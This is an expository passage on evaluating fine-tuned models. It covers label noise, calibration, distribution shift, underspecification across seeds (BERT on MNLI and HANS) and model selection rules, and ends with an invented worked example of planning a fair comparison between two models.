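The result changed when Tänzer and colleagues gave up to half of the training examples wrong labels. Training then had three phases. The training and validation scores rose quickly, then stayed level for several epochs. Finally, the model memorised the wrong labels, which raised its training score and lowered its validation score. During the level phase, the model mostly gave the correct answer on mislabelled examples. With 30% wrong labels, its validation score in that phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean data. The same network without pretraining had no level phase.

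When some training labels are wrong, a high training score can be a warning. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a model that has learned the task correctly should score about 70% on the training set. A score well above that means the model has begun to memorise the wrong labels.

The level phase may not exist when the label errors are real. *NoiseBench* (2024) compared simulated errors with real ones from crowd workers, automatic labelling and language models. Models memorised the simulated errors late in training but the real ones immediately. Real errors probably follow patterns, such as always confusing the same two categories, which a model can learn more easily than random errors. Early stopping may therefore protect less against label errors in a real dataset than experiments with shuffled labels suggest.

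Models that memorise wrong answers don't always make similar errors on new examples. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on addition problems, some with wrong answers, first learned to add correctly, even on the mislabelled examples. They later memorised the wrong answers but still had near-perfect accuracy on the validation set. Addition has an exact rule that is clear from the correctly labelled examples, which is rarely the case when judging whether a text is persuasive.

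Another warning sign is a validation loss that rises while accuracy holds steady. *Switchcraft* (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, to choose which AI model should handle a request, and repeated the training with 20 seeds. The validation loss was lowest at epochs 4 to 5 and then rose, but the F1 score kept improving slightly and levelled off at about 0.91 between epochs 7 and 12. An image classifier in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) improved more clearly, as its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss rose.

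Training past the point of lowest test loss usually worsens calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) attributes the overconfidence of many classifiers to this extra training, which researchers do because they care about the error rate. Overconfidence is harmless if only the chosen label matters, but it is harmful if, for example, a clinic sends every prediction below 90% confidence to a doctor, because too few predictions will fall below that threshold.

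Fine-tuned language models can have the same problem. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured it with the Brier score, the average of (*c* − *o*)², where *c* is the model's confidence and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. In one setting, standard fine-tuning raised the score by 14.7 points compared with the pretrained model, while the paper's method raised it by 9.1.

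A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't part of the task, such as a film title that appears only in positive reviews. Shortcuts are harder to notice because an in-distribution test set contains the same pattern, so the fitting and selection gaps stay small and only the shift gap reveals the problem. Improving the in-distribution score can also widen the shift gap. In *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), two standard changes to a Polish safety classifier each raised its in-distribution F1 and lowered its F1 on out-of-distribution prompts.

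### Harder items for every model

A shift gap can also arise because the new test items are harder, regardless of what the model has learned. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They took 10,000 new images from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, and asked crowd workers to confirm the labels as the original project had. Across a wide range of models, accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test set. The best model scored 82.9% on the original and 72.2% on the new one.

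Sampling error is about one point with 10,000 images, so it can't explain the drop. Recht and colleagues also considered overfitting to the old test set, which researchers had used to tune models for almost ten years. If this were the main cause, newer models should have lost more accuracy than older ones. But each extra point of accuracy on the old set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Reusing the test set could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

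They then built three versions of the new test set from the same pool of correctly labelled images. The versions differed only in how many crowd workers had to agree that an image showed the named object:

| How they chose the images | Average agreement among workers | Change in average accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| To match agreement rates in the original set | 73% | −11.8 |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 |
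| Highest agreement in each category | 93% | +2.1 |

Average agreement on the original set was 71%. The seemingly minor choice of which images to keep changed accuracy by about 14 points, and the drop disappeared with the clearest images.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that even the matched version was harder than intended. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the agreement rates were noisy. The original images had already passed a quality filter and the new candidates had not, so a new image with 75% agreement was more likely than an original one with the same score to be an unclear image that had scored high by chance. When 40 workers judged each image, agreement was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. After correction for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy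 remained unexplained.

Scoring rules can also make a test set look harder. Many photographs show several objects, but the standard accuracy measure accepts only one label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) tested 315 models on both sets. Scores dropped by about 6 to 14 points with the standard measure, 0 to 11 when any valid label counted as correct, and 0 to 6 with another measure designed for images with several labels.

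Recht and colleagues use a simple model to show how difficulty alone could produce their results. Each test item has a difficulty, and the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A model with skill *s* then has the accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal value is below *z*. Suppose a new test set lowers the number in brackets by 0.3 for every model. A model with 90% accuracy falls to 83.7%, and one with 80% falls to 70.6%. The weaker model loses 9.4 points and the stronger one 6.3, although the items became harder by the same amount for both. A larger drop is therefore weak evidence that a model is more overfitted, unless the two models started from the same score.

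Models A and B in the invented example started from the same score, so this explanation doesn't account for the 14-point difference between them on complaints. Researchers call this kind of advantage effective robustness, meaning higher out-of-distribution accuracy than other models with the same in-distribution accuracy. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports it on two image benchmarks for classifiers that learn what each category looks like, compared with standard ones that learn only to tell categories apart.

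### Human baselines and reference models

One check on difficulty is to give people the same test. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built new test sets for SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. They kept the procedure for writing questions almost the same and changed the source of the passages. More than 100 existing models took the tests, and the researchers themselves answered about 1,000 questions from each set after practising on 500 others. The average drops in F1, in points, were:

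| Source of passages | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The Reddit and Amazon questions were slightly harder for people, but this explains only about 3 of the 14 to 17 points that the models lost. On new Wikipedia passages, the models' scores differed from their original test scores by only 1.5 points on average, so years of competition on the same test set had produced little overfitting to it. Nearly all models also scored about the same on the public validation set as on the hidden test set. That validation set has 10,570 questions, so a model is much less likely to be selected by luck than with RTE's validation set, which has fewer than 300 examples.

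Items can be easy for people and hard for every model, so a human baseline doesn't replace a reference model. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated how hard the questions in six benchmarks are for language models, using the answers of more than 4,000 models per benchmark. These estimates correlated weakly with most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. In one set of mathematics problems, the correlation between the number of reasoning steps and difficulty for models was −0.08.

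Alderete and colleagues compared their unsafe-prompt classifiers with an 8-billion-weight reference model that followed written instructions without any training on the task. Every fine-tuned 400-million-weight classifier beat the reference model on in-distribution prompts, but the classifiers fell behind on two of three out-of-distribution sets. They trailed by 8 to 23 points on prompts written to trick safety systems. They flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 2% to 3% for the reference model.

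The reference model handled nearly all of those harmless prompts, so they can't be hard for every model. The classifiers may have learned to react to alarming words, and training on a set with more unsafe prompts than the test set may have contributed. But the reference model was also 20 times larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of size. The same model before fine-tuning is a better reference when it can already attempt the task.

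### Scores by difficulty level

Kordi and colleagues made this comparison at ten levels of difficulty. They estimated each question's difficulty β and each model's ability θ from the formula

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}},$$

which gives a model an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. They sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups, fine-tuned seven language models with 1 to 14 billion weights on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Subtracting the score of the untuned model on the same group removes the part of the drop that comes from harder questions.

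Fine-tuning helped most on groups close in difficulty to the training group, and the gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, the fine-tuned model sometimes did worse than the untuned one. On a benchmark of exam-style questions, training on the easiest group helped on neighbouring groups, but the benefit faded quickly as the questions got harder. On a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the models worse at easy ones. The pattern held across models, but single comparisons are noisy. The smallest benchmark had only about 76 questions per group, which gives an accuracy of 50% a standard error of 5.7 points, and every run used the same seed.

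A drop in accuracy from easy to hard problems is difficult to interpret without the untuned model's scores for comparison. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, accuracy on deduction puzzles generally declined with difficulty before the models had any training on them, so some of the gap between easy and hard puzzles measured after training already existed before it.

Scores by difficulty level can also distinguish between two kinds of failure that look the same in an average score. Liu, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on generated arithmetic problems, where the number of operations sets the difficulty, and tested it on problems with 2 to 20 operations. After training on easy problems, the model improved on easy test problems and got worse on harder ones, which is a shift gap. After training on too few very hard problems, it got worse at every level, because it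 had failed to learn even the kind of problem it trained on. The training loss converged in both cases, so it could not be used to tell the two failures apart.

They explain the pattern with an upper bound on the expected test loss. Leaving out some smaller terms, it is

$$\text{test loss} \;\lesssim\; \text{training loss} + C\sqrt{\frac{K}{2n}} + C\,D,$$

where *n* is the number of training examples, *K* measures how far fine-tuning moves the model from its pretrained state, *D* is the distance between the training and test distributions (from 0 to 1), and *C* is the largest possible loss. More examples shrink the term with *K* but leave the term with *D* unchanged, so extra data from the same source can close a fitting gap but not a shift gap. The bound is too loose to predict a score. It does fit their finding that the best training difficulty rises with the number of examples. Removing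 the longest tenth of the training solutions, which they treat as the hardest, helped on small mathematics datasets and hurt on large ones.

### Training briefly on the shifted data

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposes a test of why a model fails on a challenge set, which is a set of examples designed to expose a weakness. The researcher continues training the model on a small number of challenge examples, stops when the score on the original validation set has not improved for five epochs, and then measures accuracy on held-out examples from both the original dataset and the challenge set.

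They applied it to networks from before BERT that judge whether one sentence implies another. The table gives the results for one of these networks, called ESIM:

| Challenge set | Change to the examples | Gap on the challenge set | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | over 90% closed with 100 examples | held |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | over 90% closed with 100 examples | held |
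| Spelling | a misspelled word | mostly remained | held |
| Length | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | mostly remained | held |
| Numbers | new sentence pairs about quantities | closed with 100 examples | fell substantially |

When 100 examples, less than 0.03% of what the network had trained on, close the gap without lowering the original score, the original training set probably just lacked examples of that kind. When the gap remains, the network itself may be unable to handle the change. ESIM's gap on the length set was initially only 2.5 points, though, so there was little to close.

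If fine-tuning on challenge examples closes the gap but lowers the score on the original test set, this usually suggests a flaw in the challenge set. A network is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs, but three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on the number problems. About 35% of the problems contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same label. The network had learned the challenge set's shortcuts in place of the original dataset's. The test is also uninformative when nearly all challenge examples share one label, since the model can learn to give that label every time.

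Later work found a similar trade-off with BERT-type models. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 100 to 300 altered examples from a table-reading task. The model's scores rose on the altered test sets but fell on the original ones.

A gap that remains after brief training may come from the training method rather than the model's limits. When researchers retrained only the last two layers of the muscle-signal network on a new person's data, it could classify further recordings from that person, but when they retrained all the layers, it didn't generalise to new recordings at all. A researcher who tried only full retraining would have wrongly concluded that the network couldn't adapt to new people.

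## Do runs that agree on the ordinary test set also agree on harder data?

Often they do not. Runs that differ only in the seed can score within about a point of each other on in-distribution examples but tens of points apart on out-of-distribution ones. The shift gap can therefore vary a lot between seeds while the rest of the train-to-test gap hardly changes.

### One hundred runs of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and lasted three epochs. Only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data differed between runs.

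On MNLI's 9,815 validation examples, which played no part in training or selection, the 100 runs ranged in accuracy from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples. All the runs were right on 6,526 examples and all were wrong on 526. With that much agreement, the accuracy of equally good runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.19 points. The observed range suggests about 0.24, so the runs looked almost interchangeable.

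The researchers then tested the same 100 models on HANS, a challenge set of 30,000 artificial sentence pairs. Its main target is the word-overlap shortcut, which is to answer "implied" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. The shortcut often works on natural text. "She turned back to him" does imply "she turned to him". But "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". HANS has only two answers, "implied" and "not implied", so guessing gives 50%. A model that always follows the shortcut scores zero on the pairs below, where the right answer is always "not implied":

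| Type of pair | Invented example | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The poet thanked the pilot / The pilot thanked the poet | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | The poet near the pilot thanked the clerk / The clerk thanked the pilot | 4% | 41% | 76% | 18 |
| Relative clause | The poet thanked the pilot who the clerk admired / The pilot thanked the clerk | 9% | 33% | 67% | 14 |
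| Two nouns joined by "and" | The poet thanked the pilot and the clerk / The pilot thanked the clerk | 12% | 45% | 72% | 15 |
| Passive | The poet was thanked by the pilot / The poet thanked the pilot | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1 |

Sampling error can't explain this spread. With about 1,000 pairs of each type, the standard error at 19% accuracy is 1.2 points, while the observed standard deviation is 17 points. The best run on swapped sentences was only modestly better than guessing. Every run failed on passives, so a different seed would not have helped.

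### Why validation scores could not identify the better runs

MNLI has few examples in which word overlap gives the wrong answer. Suppose one validation example in 1,000 is a swapped sentence, or about ten of the 9,815. A run that gets 66% of them right then beats a run that gets none right by six or seven examples, or 0.07 percentage points, which is well below the ordinary variation between seeds. The training loss also barely separates the two runs, because a model can fit nearly all the examples with or without the shortcut.

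The training set has too few examples of the right kind, and they would still be rare in a larger sample from the same source. A shortage of training data is not the cause, since MNLI has about 393,000 training examples, roughly 157 times as many as RTE, and its validation scores are very stable.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that training favors equally, so the starting weights and data order decide which one a run reaches. They did not test this explanation. They propose reducing the variation by using models with stronger built-in biases toward certain kinds of rule, or training sets that cover more sentence structures.

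### Larger models and longer training

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned models of different sizes on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They used two training programs, one of their own and Hugging Face's Trainer. HANS accuracy here is the average over both answers, so a model that always follows the shortcut scores 50%. The table gives means and standard deviations:

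| Model | Weights (millions) | Runs, own program | MNLI, own program | HANS, own program | HANS, Trainer (3 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 | 16 | 84.0 ± 0.2 | 69.0 ± 4.0 | 54.0 ± 0.8 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 3 | 86.5 ± 0.1 | 77.8 ± 2.4 | 72.0 ± 2.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 10 | 87.5 ± 0.3 | 77.7 ± 1.7 | 73.1 ± 1.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 3 | 90.0 ± 0.4 | 82.1 ± 1.0 | 80.0 ± 0.6 |
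| ALBERT-base | 11 | 4 | 84.2 ± 0.6 | 69.2 ± 2.2 | 66.6 ± 0.8 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 4 | 85.5 ± 0.9 | 70.5 ± 1.6 | 70.6 ± 2.9 |

The larger version of each model had the higher average on HANS with both programs. It is less clear that larger models vary less between runs. With the researchers' own program, the spread narrowed in all three families, but with the Trainer it widened for BERT and ALBERT. Most of these figures come from three or four runs. For BERT-large, the 95% interval around the spread of 2.4 points is about 1.2 to 15 points, which includes BERT-base's spread of 4.0.

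A small spread on HANS can also mean that every run failed. Four smaller versions of BERT, with 4 to 42 million weights, scored between 50% and 52.3%, with standard deviations of at most 0.4 points. BERT-base with the Trainer is similar, since a mean of 54.0% leaves little room for variation.

BERT-base reached almost the same MNLI accuracy with the two programs, 83.7% and 84.0%, but its HANS accuracies were 15 points apart. Bhargava and colleagues rule out a difference in architecture and suggest that batch size may explain why their own program varied more.

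They also found that good results on HANS required longer fine-tuning, which barely changed MNLI accuracy for the larger models. They cite earlier work that traces this benefit to the few MNLI examples that resemble HANS, which models take longer to learn. An early-stopping rule that monitors MNLI accuracy could therefore end a run before the model has learned from those examples.

### Underspecification

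The general name for this problem is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This matters when those models behave differently on other data, because the procedure does not favour the ones that do better there.

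One of their illustrations is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.3 per day with β = 0.4 and *D* = 10, and also with β = 1.3 and *D* = 1. Both pairs of values fit early case counts equally well, but 40% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and only 3% at the peak of the second. More precise counts from the same early weeks would not help much in choosing between them.

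With underspecification, a model without a given defect would score just as well on the ordinary test set as a model with it, and whether a run has the defect depends on chance. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the defect improves the ordinary test score. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, and a classifier that relies on the ink can score higher on photographs collected this way. Well-trained runs should then all rely on the ink and fail together on unmarked photographs.

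In an extension of the BERT experiment, researchers pretrained the larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy on MNLI with 20 seeds. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. The researchers also used 11 other challenge tests, some of which add spelling errors or irrelevant phrases. Correlations with MNLI accuracy were mostly weak, but reached 0.40 and 0.43 on the two spelling tests. The pretraining seed also mattered, as models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to have similar scores on many of the tests.

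The problem also occurs in image classification. The same researchers fine-tuned a large image classifier on ImageNet 30 times. Mean accuracy was 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On versions of the images with severely altered contrast, the mean fell to 46.2% and the standard deviation rose to 1.9 points. Two runs disagreed on 6% of the ordinary images, but on 25% of the images in ObjectNet, a test set of objects photographed in more varied settings.

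Small test sets give noisier scores, so a wider spread on a subgroup is not always a sign of underspecification. When D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier of skin conditions ten times, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. They compared this with the variation in random groups of the same size. Only one of the four skin types they checked stood out (*p* = 0.03), and that result would not be significant after correcting for four tests.

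### When both accuracies rise together

Other evidence suggests that ordinary test accuracy is an excellent guide to out-of-distribution accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on the two kinds of data, using a scale that stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. On many pairs of datasets, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line:

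$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{out-of-distribution accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy}) + b,$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function and *a* and *b* depend on the two datasets. For ImageNet and its rebuilt test set, the line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. On satellite photographs from later years, scored on the worst-performing world region, it explained 98.4%. Changing the settings, the length of training or the number of training examples moved a model along the line, but not off it. Where such a line holds, choosing the model with the best in-distribution score also chooses the best one for the shifted data.

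This is compatible with the BERT results, because a correlation across models of very different quality is weak evidence about runs that are nearly equal. Suppose that models differ in ordinary accuracy with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that out-of-distribution accuracy follows a straight line with a scatter of one point around it. The line then explains 99.6% of the variation. If seeds of one model have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points on the ordinary test and the same scatter around the line, the correlation between the two accuracies falls to 0.2. The experiment by Bhargava and colleagues shows both patterns. Across model families, higher MNLI accuracy generally came with higher HANS accuracy, but runs of the same model varied on HANS even though they barely differed on MNLI.

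Whether the straight line appears also depends on the type of shift. Miller and colleagues prove that it does in a simple setting where two classes form round clouds of points and the shift moves them in a random direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly unrelated to whatever a particular model relies on, so the shift affects all models similarly. The proof fails if someone chooses the direction with knowledge of the models. D'Amour and colleagues give a theoretical example in which a small shift chosen this way roughly triples one model's error but hardly affects another with the same ordinary accuracy. HANS is closer to a chosen shift than to a random one, since its designers picked shortcuts that models trained on MNLI were likely to learn.

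Miller and colleagues also found natural shifts where this linear relationship does not hold. In one dataset of breast tissue images, the out-of-distribution images come from a hospital that is not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored between 50%, the level of random guessing, and 95% on the new one. The variation remained when they averaged ten runs of each model. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation between the two accuracies, while strong data augmentation (randomly altering the training images) reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

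Fine-tuning a pretrained model can also change the relationship. For two of the shifts Miller and colleagues tested, models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. For photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, the pretrained models followed a different line, and its position seemed to depend on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training.

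Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can make in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negatively correlated. A researcher who tunes on in-distribution data would then tend to choose settings that do worse out of distribution. The two changes to a Polish safety classifier fit this pattern, since they raised its in-distribution F1 and lowered its out-of-distribution F1, but two changes are too few to establish a correlation.

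### Choosing a run for shifted data

When seeds have similar validation scores, choosing the one with the highest score is close to choosing at random for the shifted data. The correlation between MNLI and HANS scores is 0.07, so picking the run with the best MNLI score out of ten should raise the HANS score by about 0.1 standard deviations. The same applies to choosing among checkpoints with similar validation scores. Validation data are still useful for rejecting failed runs.

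A researcher can instead choose the run that scores best on the harder data. In the experiment by McCoy and colleagues, accuracy on all the pairs where word overlap misleads averaged 28%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the scores are roughly normal, the best of ten runs would score about 46% on average. With thousands of pairs, most of that gain would carry over to other pairs of the same kind, but 46% is still worse than guessing.

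The examples used to choose a run have become validation data, so the final score needs different examples. Holding back some HANS pairs would give a fair score on HANS but would not show how the chosen run handles other shifts. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, HANS accuracy correlated only weakly (about −0.1 to 0.2) with accuracy on the other challenge tests, so a run that avoids the word-overlap shortcut may be no better than average at handling negation or misspelled words.

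Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much the selection rule matters. They used seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs and cartoons of the same objects. They trained on all but one domain, tested on the remaining one, and compared three ways of choosing among 20 random settings:

- Score each model on held-out examples from the training domains. This assumes that the new domain resembles them.
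- Leave out each training domain in turn, score the settings on it, and retrain on all the training domains with the settings that did best on average. This assumes that the new domain differs from the training domains about as much as they differ from one another.
- Score each model on held-out examples from the test domain itself, which would not be available in practice.

They applied these rules to ordinary training and to eight methods designed for shifted data. The table gives test accuracy for ordinary training and for one of those methods, invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that have the same relationship to the label in every domain:

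| Selection rule | Ordinary training, average of seven datasets | Ordinary training, coloured digits | Invariant risk minimisation, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test domain | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Choosing models with test-domain data raised the average accuracy of ordinary training by about two points. On the coloured digits, where the link between image and label changes between domains, the better method depends on the selection rule. Invariant risk minimisation is 11.7 points better than ordinary training when both use test-domain data, and 0.2 points worse when both use the training domains. If only invariant risk minimisation used test-domain data, its lead would be 18.2 points. Averaged over all seven datasets, none of the eight methods beat ordinary training by more than a point under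 any rule.

The coloured digits are also the main reason that leaving one domain out looks weak. On the other six datasets, ordinary training averages 68.7% with leave-one-out, compared with 69.5% with the training-domain rule and 70.7% with test-domain data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider selecting models on the test domain a valid way to benchmark methods. They recommend that researchers who do it say so and limit their access to the data. In their experiments, each method could use the test domain only 20 times, once per setting. They also trained every model for the same number of steps and scored only the final checkpoint, which ruled out early stopping on the test domain.

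A team with labelled data from several sources can use the leave-one-out rule without touching the test data. To choose a sentiment classifier for phone complaints, it could train on film and book reviews, score the settings on restaurant reviews, and then repeat this with each of the other two sources held out. If all its labelled examples are film reviews, it can use only the first rule.

### How many more runs a harder test needs

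Because seeds differ more on harder data, comparing two methods there takes more runs. The table applies the usual sample-size formula (5% significance level, 90% chance of detecting a real difference) to the spreads that McCoy and colleagues and Bhargava and colleagues measured for BERT-base:

| Test | Standard deviation | Runs per method to detect 5 points | Runs per method to detect 10 points |
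|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI validation set | 0.24 | under 5 | under 5 |
| HANS, all pairs | 4 | 14 | under 5 |
| HANS, pairs where word overlap misleads | 12 | 121 | 31 |
| HANS, swapped subject and object | 17 | 243 | 61 |

These numbers are approximate, particularly in the last row, where many scores are near zero and so can't be normally distributed. Comparing models on the average over all HANS pairs takes far fewer runs than comparing them on the hardest parts of HANS, but the average may not show which part improved. Three seeds may be plenty for a claim about MNLI but nearly useless for a claim about swapped sentences, even when both scores come from the same trained models.

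### Behaviour that the training task does not measure

Fine-tuned models also have properties that no validation set for the task measures. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned their 100 BERT models to rate how similar two sentences are, and the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. They then measured whether each model rated "a woman is walking" as closer than "a man is walking" to the same sentence about a doctor, a nurse or another worker. The correlation between this preference and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, and was largely unrelated to how well a model did the task.

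Safety can vary similarly. In an experiment by Fraser and colleagues, the share of harmful requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across five seeds. The models generated text at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to their answers. With 440 requests, that randomness alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2 points, so five scores would typically span up to 4.6 points. The 9-point range is wider, but it is the widest among 40 combinations of model, dataset, epoch and temperature, so by itself it is weak evidence of how much the seed matters. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness in generation, leaving only the differences between seeds.

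The stopping point also affected safety. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the share of harmful requests fulfilled rose or stayed level as fine-tuning continued. Two checkpoints with similar validation loss can therefore differ in safety, and a stopping rule that monitors only the loss can't detect the difference.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, looked at 32 cognitive biases, such as a preference for keeping things as they are. They fine-tuned two language models, OLMo with 7 billion weights and T5 with 11 billion, on two instruction datasets with three seeds each. For each bias, they compared the model's answers to a neutral question and to a version designed to trigger the bias. The resulting score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic effect and a negative score means the opposite of the human bias. These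 are some of the results:

| Model and instruction data | Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | Accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | Preference for the status quo | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | Extra weight on negative information | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
| T5, Flan | Accuracy on MMLU | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| T5, Flan | Favouring one's own group | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 |

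With one seed, a researcher could have reported either that OLMo prefers the status quo or that it prefers change, depending on the seed. These are extreme cases. Across all 32 biases, the median standard deviation for OLMo with Tulu-2 was 0.08, and eight biases varied by 0.02 or less. Itzhak and colleagues found that bias scores varied only slightly more between seeds than accuracy on separate MMLU subject groups did. Overall MMLU accuracy varies less because it averages over all the subjects.

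Averaging over three seeds recovered part of a stable pattern of biases. The averaged bias scores correlated with those of the original, fully fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Models that shared a pretrained starting point had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, and the same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

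## How is a sound comparison run and reported?

The comparison below runs from the first plan to the final sentence. The task, the models and all of the numbers are invented.

A shop has 1,200 customer messages labelled "urgent" or "not urgent". Sixty per cent are not urgent, so a failed run that labels every message "not urgent" scores 60%. The shop wants to fine-tune one of two pretrained models, Ash or Birch, and can do at most 40 training runs. It also has an outside test set of 500 labelled messages from a second shop, which are longer and less formal than its own.

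### Before the first run

The shop writes down its plan before training anything. Birch costs more to operate, so the shop would choose it only for a gain of at least two points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends setting such a threshold in advance, because otherwise people tend to redefine a win to fit the difference they observe. The plan also lists the seeds, so that nobody can quietly replace an unlucky one. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two kinds of neural network in simulated grid worlds, used a plan file that named three pilot seeds and gave a rule for generating 27 more. Both networks trained with the same 30 seeds.

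**Splits.** The shop sets aside 200 random messages as a validation set, keeping the 60/40 mix of labels. It then randomly splits the other 1,000 into 800 for training and 200 for testing, and repeats this to get ten splits. For the final runs, it pairs each split with its own seed and uses the same ten pairs for both models. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, recommend splitting repeatedly when data are scarce. They count tuning and checkpoint selection as part of the method under comparison, provided these steps use nothing from the test set. The shop slightly violates this condition, because its tuning runs train on messages that later appear in some of the test sets. Repeating the tuning within every split would remove the overlap but take 220 runs.

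The shop also looks for near-identical messages on both sides of a split. Pant and colleagues ran a similar check on their Nepali data and reported one answer in both the training and validation sets, and three in both the training and test sets.

**Schedule and stopping rule.** Every run uses Adam with bias correction, batches of 16 and 20 epochs, which is 1,000 steps. The learning rate warms up for 100 steps and then falls linearly to zero. The program measures validation accuracy every 50 steps, and no run stops early. The shop scores the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, breaking ties by lower validation loss. A run below 65% counts as failed but stays in the averages.

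### Equal tuning effort

Each model gets the same five learning rates with two seeds each, which uses 20 of the 40 runs. The validation accuracies of the two seeds, in percent, are:

| Peak learning rate | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 80.0, 81.0 | 83.5, 84.5 |
| 0.00002 | 82.5, 83.5 | 86.5, 87.5 |
| 0.00003 | 84.0, 86.0 | 87.0, 86.0 |
| 0.00005 | 86.0, 87.0 | 86.5, 84.5 |
| 0.0001 | 87.0, 60.0 | 60.0, 60.0 |

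The shop picks 0.00005 for Ash and 0.00002 for Birch, the rates with the highest averages. If it had used only the first seed, it would have picked 0.0001 for Ash, a rate at which the second run failed.

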